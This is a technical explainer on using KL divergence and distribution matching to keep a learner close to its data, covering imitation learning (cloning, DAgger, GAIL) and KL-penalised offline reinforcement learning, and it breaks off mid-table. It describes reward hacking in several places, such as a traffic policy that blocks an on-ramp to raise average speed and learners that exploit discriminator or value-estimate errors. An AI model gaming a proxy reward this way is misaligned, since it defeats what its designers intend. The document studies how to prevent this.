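# Keeping a learner near its data: KL divergence and distribution matching as a guard against proxy exploitation

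## Proxies, visitation distributions and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. This reward is nearly always a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers want but is harder to compute. A city wants short journeys and a hospital wants healthy patients, but the program needs a formula, or a second program that predicts what people would approve of. A learner that optimises a proxy hard enough often finds behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is bad by the true reward. One common precaution is to subtract from the learner's reward a penalty that grows as it departs from a body of existing behaviour. Most versions of the penalty use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

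Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give an example of proxy exploitation from traffic control. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where most cars followed a standard model of human driving and the learner set the acceleration of a few automated ones. The aim was a short average commute, but the experimenters rewarded average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks earned more reward by stopping the automated cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, so average speed rises when nobody merges, but the cars on the ramp never finish their commutes.

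Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the damage in the same simulator, using the negative of total commute time as the true reward. Human-like driving scored −2.28 (in thousands), while a policy trained on average speed alone scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. Every type of penalty they tried, at its best setting, brought the median score back above that of human-like driving. Average speed was a reasonable proxy at first because it correlated with short commutes in human-like driving. But human drivers hardly ever stop and stay on an on-ramp, so that correlation gave no information about what happens when they do. Proxy exploitation is a rise in the proxy that comes with a fall in the true reward, and it is called reward hacking when the proxy is a reward.

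### Where the learner goes

A state s describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of the cars. An action a is what the learner does in that state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and the environment then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

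Rewards arrive at every step, and most of the theory gives later ones less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return of a policy under a reward R is

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of [R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …].

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the return a weighted average of rewards. If we apply the same weights to the probability of being in state s and taking action a at each step, we get the visitation distribution, also called the occupancy measure:

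μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γP(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + …].

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a car reaches the end of the ramp at step 10. If it stands still there forever, standing at the end of the ramp makes up 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its visitation distribution. If it pauses there for only one step, the share is about 0.9%.

Now collect the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time. Each R(s,a) appears with total weight μ(s,a), so

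J(π, R) = the sum over all s and a of μ(s,a) R(s,a).

A policy's return is its average reward under its visitation distribution, and its proxy return is the average proxy reward under the same distribution. The proxy's error in evaluating a policy is therefore the average of (proxy − true reward) under that distribution, and errors in situations the policy never reaches contribute nothing. But training searches over many policies. An overestimate in any situation the learner can reach attracts the learner, and the error starts to count once the learner gets there. An underestimate does harm by keeping the learner away from something good.

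Let ν(s,a) be the visitation distribution of the data, and let the density ratio w(s,a) = μ(s,a)/ν(s,a) be the learner's probability of a state and action divided by the data's. Then the proxy's average error on the learner is the average over the data of w × (proxy − true reward). A small average error on the data can become a large one on the learner if w is large where the proxy is inaccurate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this change of measure to work out the worst true reward compatible with the proxy's accuracy on a reference policy, the policy from which a penalty measures departures. Where the reference policy never goes, ν is zero, the ratio has no finite value, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

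### Two directions of KL, and chi-squared

A penalty on departures from the data is therefore a penalty on large density ratios, and the choice of divergence determines how fast the penalty grows with those ratios. For two distributions p and q, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of ln(p/q) over samples from p, measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric in p and q. Forward KL is KL(data ‖ learner), and reverse KL is KL(learner ‖ data). *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses the same convention, putting the fixed distribution first in the forward direction and the one being optimised first in the reverse direction.

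Both are f-divergences, as is the chi-squared divergence. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) defines an f-divergence as the average of f(p/q) over samples from q, for some convex function f. In terms of the density ratio w, reverse KL is the learner's average of ln w, while chi-squared is the learner's average of w, minus 1. A ratio of 50 therefore counts as 3.9 in the KL average and as 50 in the chi-squared average.

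Suppose a state has three actions, which appear in the data with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The learner takes them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so half of its behaviour is now an action that makes up 1% of the data. In the reverse KL, the third action contributes 0.50 × ln 50, about 1.96, and the other two subtract about 0.17 each, for a total of 1.61 nats. The forward KL weights each term by the action's probability in the data, so the third action contributes only −0.04. The other two contribute 0.35 and 0.33, for a total of 0.64 nats. Chi-squared is about 24, almost all of it from the third action.

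| Data | Learner | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 249 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |

In the second row, the third action is ten times rarer in the data. Reverse KL rises by a little over one nat, chi-squared rises tenfold, and forward KL barely changes. In the last row, the learner gives the rare action zero probability. Forward KL is infinite because that action still appears in the data, while the other two measures are close to zero.

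The first two rows matter most for guarding against proxy exploitation. Suppose the proxy is right about the common actions but overrates the rare one by 10 points. Its average error is 0.1 in the original data, too small to notice, but 5 under the learner. Forward KL detects that change poorly, and even reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for chi-squared partly for this reason, though a handful of rare events can dominate it.

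Textbooks usually explain the two directions by what happens when the learner cannot reproduce the data exactly. Ke and colleagues imagine demonstrators who swerve left or right around a tree equally often, and a learner whose steering must follow one bell curve of fixed width. The curve that minimises forward KL has to cover both sides, so its centre points at the tree. The curve that minimises reverse KL covers only one side, so the learner steers safely past the tree. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

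That intuition is about fitting a distribution without a reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does not necessarily carry over to a learner that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty. For such a learner, the direction of the KL determines which family of distributions is optimal, but the number of modes that survive depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of reward differences relative to the reference probabilities. Either direction can therefore produce varied or narrow behaviour.

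### Comparing actions, visits or whole trajectories

The three-action example had one state. With many states, a penalty can compare the learner with the data at any of three levels.

At the level of actions, KL divergence compares the learner's policy π(·|s) with the data's policy β(·|s) in each state and averages the result over states. This takes little compute, because both policies output the probabilities directly. Methods differ in which states they average over. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compares the objectives of the main imitation methods, the simplest of which, behavioural cloning, averages over the expert's states. A penalty during reinforcement learning normally averages over the states the learner reaches.

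A visitation-level penalty compares μ(s,a) with ν(s,a). This is harder because no formula gives these distributions directly, so the experimenter has to estimate their ratio. A common method is to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the learner's states and actions from those in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that a perfect discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, equals the logarithm of that ratio.

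The remaining option is to compare the distributions over whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions.

For KL an exact identity, the chain rule, ties the action level to the visitation level. Write μ(s,a) as μ(s)π(a|s) and ν(s,a) as ν(s)β(a|s). The logarithm of their ratio splits into ln[μ(s)/ν(s)] plus ln[π(a|s)/β(a|s)], and averaging over the learner's visits gives

KL(μ(s,a) ‖ ν(s,a)) = KL(μ(s) ‖ ν(s)) + the average over s from μ of KL(π(·|s) ‖ β(·|s)).

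*Dual-Force* (2025), a paper on learning diverse behaviours from fixed data, includes this short proof. An action-level penalty on the learner's own states is the second term alone, so it does not measure the first term, the difference in how often states are visited. Because neither term can be negative, the KL over states is never larger than the KL over states and actions, as *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) also shows. The same paper proves that adding the next state to the state-action comparison leaves the KL unchanged when both policies act in the same environment.

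In a toy example, a car starts on a highway on-ramp and at each step either waits or merges; once it has merged, it stays on the highway. Drivers in the data wait with probability one half, while the learner always waits and blocks the ramp. The action KL on the ramp is ln 2, about 0.7 nats, and since the learner never leaves the ramp, its average action KL is the same. With γ again 0.99, the drivers spend only about 2% of their discounted time on the ramp, against the learner's 100%, so the state KL is ln 50.5, about 3.9 nats. This makes up most of the visitation KL, which is 4.6 nats.

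Trajectories bring the environment in, and then it drops out again. The probability of a trajectory under π is the probability of the first state times, for every step, π(aₜ|sₜ)T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ). Divide this by the probability of the same trajectory under β. If both policies face the same environment, the first-state probabilities cancel and so does every T. What remains is the product of π(aₜ|sₜ)/β(aₜ|sₜ), whose logarithm is a sum over steps. Averaging each term over the learner's actions in state sₜ turns it into the KL between the two policies in that state, so

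KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of β) = the expected sum, along the learner's trajectories, of KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ β(·|sₜ)).

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this for conversations, where the environment includes the other speaker. Computing the divergence doesn't require the probabilities of the user's replies, though the average still runs over conversations that include those replies. The same cancellation works in the forward direction, with an average over the demonstrator's trajectories. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, explain that the learner and expert must have equivalent embodiments for this to work. A robot that copies a person's arm movements may well not meet this condition, and then a term for the difference in dynamics stays in the sum.

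In the toy example, a trajectory of 100 steps has a KL of 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats, against 4.6 nats for the visits. The trajectory KL is always at least as large as the visitation KL. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this from the chain rule. Dropping a variable removes a term that cannot be negative, so the KL can only fall or stay the same, and a visitation distribution drops the order of events in the trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for every f-divergence, with visits averaged over a fixed number of steps.

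So an action-level penalty limits the visitation KL, but only loosely. The bound comes from picking one step at random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t, and comparing the trajectories up to that step. This shows that the visitation KL is at most the average action KL divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, an average action KL of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the visitation KL is at most 1 nat. The bound loosens as the horizon grows, so a small difference in actions puts less of a limit on where the learner goes.

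If the divergence is zero at one of the three levels, it is zero at the other two. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) restates a 2007 result of Syed and Schapire that each achievable visitation distribution over states and actions comes from exactly one policy, given by μ(s,a)/μ(s). A learner that matches the visitation distribution exactly therefore also matches the actions in every state it visits. The choice of level matters when a learner matches the data imperfectly or departs from it on purpose.

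### Three purposes

Whether a perfect match is even desirable depends on why the designer wants the learner near the data.

Osa and colleagues describe imitation learning as choosing the policy that minimises the difference between the expert's and the learner's distributions of behaviour. This divergence is the whole objective of the basic problem, which needs no reward, and a divergence of zero is full success. The demonstrations have to be good, because a learner that copies them perfectly also copies their faults.

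In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded rewards may be correct, but the learner's value estimates can still be wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the setting as one where a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, collects a dataset once, and the learner trains on it without ever acting in the environment. Many methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the total discounted reward that should follow it, and then favour the actions with high estimates. For an action that the dataset lacks, the estimate is extrapolation, and the learner cannot try the action to check it. Staying near the data here means avoiding estimates that the data cannot support. It does not mean reducing the divergence to zero, because the aim is to do better than the behaviour policy. The data may be mediocre, provided they have coverage, meaning they include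 the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

The blocked on-ramp is a different failure. Unlimited time in the simulator and exact knowledge of every action's consequences would not have prevented it, because the fault lay in the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between their work and offline reinforcement learning superficial, since the difficulty there is a lack of coverage, while in their setting it is a wrong reward. To guard against a wrong reward, the reference policy has to be acceptable, because the learner falls back on it when the penalty is strong. The proxy also has to track the true reward under that policy.

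Unlimited data of the same kind would affect the three cases differently. An imitator would match its demonstrator and do no better. An offline learner's estimates would become accurate for everything the behaviour policy does, and within that range the penalty could shrink towards zero. In the traffic simulator, more hours of recorded human driving would not make average speed a better measure of performance when ramps are blocked.

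Learned reward models, which are used heavily in language-model training, partly fit each of the last two purposes. Such a model is estimated from a finite set of people's judgements of sample outputs, and it can be unreliable on outputs unlike those samples for the same reason that a value estimate can. Collecting judgements on the new outputs may repair it. While the reward model stays fixed, though, the learner is in the same position as the cars on the ramp: it can explore without limit, but more exploration only makes it better at finding the reward model's errors.

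## Imitation learning as matching the demonstrator's visitation distribution

The simplest imitation method, behavioural cloning, treats the task as prediction. It takes the states that the demonstrator visited and trains a policy to give high probability to the action the demonstrator chose in each. The loss is the average of −ln π(a|s) over the recorded states and actions. With β for the demonstrator's policy and ν for the demonstrator's visitation distribution, Ghasemipour and colleagues rewrite it as

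cloning loss = the average over s from ν of KL(β(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)) + a constant,

where the constant measures how random the demonstrator's own choices are. Cloning therefore minimises forward KL over actions, and it compares the two policies only in states where the demonstrator went. It leaves out the other term in the chain rule, KL(ν(s) ‖ μ(s)), which compares how often each state comes up. The omission is harmless for a perfect clone, but real clones have some error left over.

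### How small errors compound

Suppose a learner steering a car drifts slightly towards the edge of the road. The demonstrator never drove there, so the training data contain no example of how to get back, and the learner's next action is a guess that may take the car further off course. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate Ross and Bagnell's earlier worst-case bound on the damage such errors can cause.

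Suppose a task lasts H steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each, and the learner disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states the demonstrator would have been in, so its chance of making that mistake at a given step is at most its error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. Over H steps, the chance of any mistake is therefore at most Hε. After a mistake, there is no guarantee on the learner's behavior, and it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most H. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Hε × H = H²ε.

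If errors simply added up, a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1% would produce 0.1 mistakes on average, but the bound allows 10. Some problems do behave this badly, and Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a predictor takes its own previous output as input. In a simple version, the task is to repeat a 0 or a 1 along a line of 100 places, and the predictor flips the digit with probability 0.001 at each place. After one flip, every digit is wrong until another flip undoes it, so the expected number of wrong digits is about 4.7.

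Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. After an initial round of cloning, the experimenter runs the learner, asks the expert what they would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The guarantee becomes uHε plus a constant, where ε is the error on states that the learners themselves visited and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver recovers within a few steps. Beside a cliff it can be as large as H, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. The method also needs an expert who will label large numbers of states they would never have reached themselves. Even so, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method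 for reducing compounding errors.

### When the horizon penalty disappears

The H² bound is stated for a given ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analyze how well a learner does after n demonstrations, and they get a much better result for cloning with the log loss above.

Minimising the log loss over actions is the same as fitting the distribution of whole demonstrations by maximum likelihood, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Standard statistical results then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the demonstrator's. This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are the probabilities of a trajectory under the learner and the demonstrator. It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 2 when they don't overlap. If the learner chooses among N policies,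 including the demonstrator's, and sees n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, which contains no term for the number of steps.

To turn this into a statement about reward, Foster and colleagues look at the probability that learner and demonstrator disagree at least once in a trajectory. Trajectories without a disagreement earn the same reward, so the gap in return is at most R times that probability, where R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. For a deterministic demonstrator, the probability is in turn at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. The step that avoids compounding is a symmetry: it makes no difference whether we count disagreements along the demonstrator's runs or along the learner's, because the runs are identical until the first one. The result is

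gap in return ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n.

In the older derivation, the chance of any mistake was Hε, and the usual estimate of ε was of order ln N/n. The new analysis bounds this chance directly by a quantity of order ln N/n, which removes one factor of H. The other factor of H becomes R. With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a total reward between 0 and 1, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, regardless of their length.

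This result holds only under several conditions. If reward arrives at every step, R grows with H, so the gap grows linearly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, ln N grows with H too, and the gap grows as H² when reward arrives at every step. If the demonstrator is stochastic, the rate slows from 1/n to 1/√n in general, and with reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H². The demonstrator's policy must also be among the candidates. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes a bound for the case where it is not, with an extra term for the Hellinger distance to the best available policy that does not shrink with more data.

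Foster and colleagues also prove that when reward arrives at every step, no method can in general improve on linear growth, even if it can query the expert. DAgger's advantage must therefore come from features of the particular problem. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised gap stayed flat or fell slightly as the horizon grew.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when a demonstrator's actions are randomly corrupted, the worst-case error of every method limited to recorded demonstrations grows exponentially with the horizon. If each action independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no corrupted actions.

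The other result concerns continuous actions. A language model can reproduce a demonstrator's exact word, but a learner that steers at 2.01 degrees where the demonstrator steered at 2.00 is at the maximum Hellinger distance from the demonstrator. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. They prove that any smooth, deterministic imitator still makes larger errors when it runs than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has an expert who stabilises it but would destabilise the other, so an imitator that copies the demonstrations closely must destabilise one of them. No training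 method avoids this if the learner cannot interact with the environment or the expert.

In their simulation of such a system, cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by removing noise in stages, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. Committing to several actions at once, called action chunking, helps because the learner makes fewer decisions based on states its own errors have shifted. Demonstrations that cover more of the state space also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the two remedies together. If disturbances grow on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues show that demonstrations alone cannot prevent exponential error in the worst case.

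These are constructed worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions. But the problem also occurs in practice. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark in which the learner moves a peg to strike a ball, cloning still performed worse than the expert when given sixty times more demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee that a robot will complete its task.

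### Matching visits with a discriminator

Another approach restores the missing state term and matches the visitation distributions themselves. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached this idea through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. They proved that if any reward function is allowed, a learner that optimises the recovered reward plus a bonus for randomness ends up with exactly the demonstrator's visitation distribution.

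An exact match to a finite dataset would be useless, though. In a large environment the demonstrations miss nearly every state and action, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a softer comparison, which a neural network can extend to situations near the recorded ones. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
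2. Train a discriminator D(s,a) to output the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round.)
3. Give the learner a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each state and action it recorded.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on this reward, in small steps so that noise does not throw it off.

With equal numbers of samples from ν and μ, the discriminator's objective at each state and action is ν ln D + μ ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives ν/D = μ/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is D = ν/(ν + μ). Rearranging gives (1 − D)/D = μ/ν, which is the density ratio w.

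Substituting that discriminator into the objective and summing over states and actions gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between μ and ν, minus ln 4. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, so it is symmetric and always finite. The reward in step 3 comes from the ln(1 − D) term, the only part that depends on the learner's behaviour once the discriminator is fixed.

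A different formula for the reward gives a different divergence. If the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals −ln w, its average over the learner's visits is minus the reverse KL, so maximising it minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine, does this. They also propose f-MAX, which extends the approach to most other f-divergences, and Ke and colleagues independently developed a similar method. For forward KL, Ghasemipour and colleagues propose a separate method, FAIRL, with a reward of (ln w)/w, whose average over the learner's visits is minus the forward KL.

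| Density ratio w | D | AIRL (reverse KL) | GAIL (Jensen–Shannon) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −2.3 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The bottom row roughly matches the toy example, where the car that waits forever on the on-ramp waits there about 100 times as often as the drivers in the data. AIRL's reward keeps falling as the ratio rises, but GAIL's flattens out near zero, so behaviour that is 100 times too frequent earns almost the same reward as behaviour that is 10 times too frequent.

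FAIRL's column looks odd because its reward has the right average value but not the right gradient. A policy update holds the discriminator fixed, and under that condition the reward whose gradient matches forward KL is 1/w. In the top row, that reward would be 10, but FAIRL's is −23. FAIRL's updates therefore do not perform gradient descent on the forward KL, which affects how we read its results.

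### When demonstrators disagree

The choice of divergence matters most when the learner cannot match the demonstrators exactly. Besides the tree example, Ke and colleagues tested a choice among three actions. The demonstrators take the first two equally often and never take the third. The learner can always take the first, always take the second, or follow a mixed policy that sometimes takes each of the three.

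Minimising forward KL selects the mixed policy, because forward KL is infinite for a learner that drops one of the demonstrated actions. Minimising reverse KL selects a single action, because reverse KL is infinite for the mixed policy, which sometimes takes a third action that no demonstrator took. Jensen–Shannon is finite for all three policies, and a short calculation shows that it favours a single action if the mixed policy takes the third action more than half the time, and the mixed policy if less. On a small grid with an undesirable centre square, Ke and colleagues found that minimising reverse KL produced a policy that kept to one demonstrated route, while minimising either of the other two divergences produced one that interpolated between routes.

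For a learner that must avoid unfamiliar situations, losing half of the demonstrated behaviour is usually the safer failure. But much recent robotics work avoids the choice by making the policy more expressive. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, explains that cloning with a squared-error loss averages the valid actions and produces an invalid one in between. It describes instead using a generative model, such as a diffusion policy, that can represent several separate options.

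### Scores with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. Each demonstration contributed only about 50 states and actions. For four of the tasks, the average scores were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
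| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL matched the expert from four demonstrations on tasks where cloning learned almost nothing. On Reacher, cloning did better, and GAIL with four demonstrations scored below the −43 that random actions achieved. GAIL also trained in the simulator, which cloning did not. On HalfCheetah, it took 25 million simulator steps, compared with roughly 200 recorded steps from the expert. Methods that match the expert's visitation distribution using only a fixed dataset cannot use this extra training.

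Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to find out which difference from cloning mattered, the state term or the direction of the KL. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. With 32, cloning reached only 872, while AIRL scored 8,347, FAIRL 8,302 and DAgger 8,418. They conclude that matching the states accounts for most of the gain. DAgger's score supports this, because DAgger trains by prediction, as cloning does, but on the states the learner reaches. FAIRL's score is weaker evidence about the direction of the KL, because of the problem with its gradient and because all the demonstrations came from a single trained policy, which left no disagreements between demonstrators to resolve.

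### The discriminator as a new proxy

GAIL needs no hand-written reward, but its learner still optimises the output of a neural network, the discriminator. That output is a proxy for similarity to the demonstrator, and it is accurate only where the discriminator has trained on enough behaviour from both the learner and the demonstrator. Its advantage over a fixed reward model is that when the learner finds behaviour that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the demonstrator's, that behaviour enters the next round of training as a negative example. An exploit therefore persists only if the discriminator cannot detect it or training stops too soon.

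Retraining does not fix the opposite error, in which the discriminator relies on a real difference that is irrelevant to the task. In *KlaskTron-IL*, GAIL trained without visible trouble, but the resulting play was poor. The discriminator may have distinguished the learner from the demonstrator by the size of their actions alone, which would have pushed the learner to imitate speeds more than play. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, but this does not show that imitation worked, because accuracy is near chance both when the learner matches the demonstrator well and when the discriminator misses most of the differences. This discriminator saw one moment at a time, and the paper suggests giving it a history of observations and a more expressive network.

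If a discriminator perfectly separates the demonstrator's data from the learner's, everything the learner does gets nearly the same reward, so the reward gives little guidance on how to improve. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reproduces this failure on a motion-imitation method. It also reports that the discriminator's predictions varied widely as it kept training, even with the policy frozen. The paper's own method drops adversarial training and uses a generative model to learn a reward from the demonstrations.

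An overconfident discriminator is especially harmful under GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), which grows without limit as D approaches 1. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes how a discriminator early in training can score poor behaviour near 1, which makes the reward spike, and reports a fix that caps the reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues clipped the discriminator's raw output and penalised the discriminator for steep gradients.

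Ke and colleagues found that their versions of GAIL and the reverse-KL method kept getting stuck on harder control tasks. They got reliable convergence only by mixing in the true reward with a weight of 0.2, so those runs were not pure imitation. Other researchers combine imitation and task rewards on purpose. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's reward to a task reward so that the learner cannot score well with unrealistic music. Discriminators for language models have similar problems, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an under-trained one can lead to reward hacking.

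If the match is perfect, the learner gets the same reward as the demonstrator under every reward function, including the true one, so a mistake in specifying the reward cannot affect the learner. But the learner also copies the demonstrator's faults. If one driver in twenty cuts in dangerously, a perfect imitator of the group does so just as often. Foster and colleagues' bound has the same limit, because it covers only the gap between the learner and the demonstrator and does not assume that the demonstrator performs well.

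## Offline reinforcement learning with a penalty on the policy's actions

Offline reinforcement learning is meant to improve on the behaviour in its data, usually by favouring actions with a high value estimate, Q(s,a). That estimate is a proxy even when every recorded reward is correct, and a learner that maximises it tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated.

### How value estimates go wrong

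For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, a standard method moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ × the maximum over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

The reward comes from the data, but the rest of the target comes from Q itself, which is known as bootstrapping. The maximum runs over every possible action, including those that nobody took in s′. For those actions, Q is a neural network's extrapolation, too high for some and too low for others, and the maximum picks out the overestimates.

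Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, and the estimates are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. With γ at 0.99, one round of training makes the target about 1.52 too high. The next round starts from the inflated estimates, passes the inflation back to earlier states and adds a new error. If this continues, the overestimate settles at 0.99 × 1.54/(1 − 0.99), or about 152. By comparison, no true value can be above 100 if no reward is above 1.

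No new experience corrects these overestimates, which is why, according to *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline methods need to stay near the data.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard method on recordings of an expert at HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Its value estimates became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and more data did not help. Unpenalised learners often did well on data from a random policy, where every action appears. This suggests that missing actions caused the failure, since the expert's data were better in every other respect.

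Some methods learn a model of the environment and train the policy inside it. The policy can then exploit the model's errors by choosing actions for which the model wrongly predicts good results. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) describes one method that guards against this by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model is unreliable, and another that ends the simulated episode when several models disagree about what an action will do.

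### The best policy under a KL penalty

The most common precaution for value estimates is a reverse-KL penalty on actions. In each state, the learner chooses π(·|s) to maximise

the average of Q(s,a) over a from π − λ KL(π(·|s) ‖ β(·|s)),

where β is the behaviour policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, write Q as λ ln exp(Q/λ) and combine the two terms into

−λ × the average over a from π of ln[π(a|s) / (β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ))].

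Let Z(s) be the sum of β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) over all actions. Dividing by Z turns these products into a probability distribution π\*, and the objective becomes λ ln Z(s) − λ KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore

π\*(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Z(s).

Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change the best policy, because dividing by Z cancels it. Researchers therefore usually write the formula with the advantage, which is Q(s,a) minus the average value of the state. The best policy is then the behaviour policy reweighted by exp(advantage/λ).

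Suppose the data contain action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time. The estimated values are 5 for A and 10 for B, but B's true value is 0.

| λ | Share of B | KL (nats) | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.01 | 0 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 5.55 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 9.98 | 0.02 |

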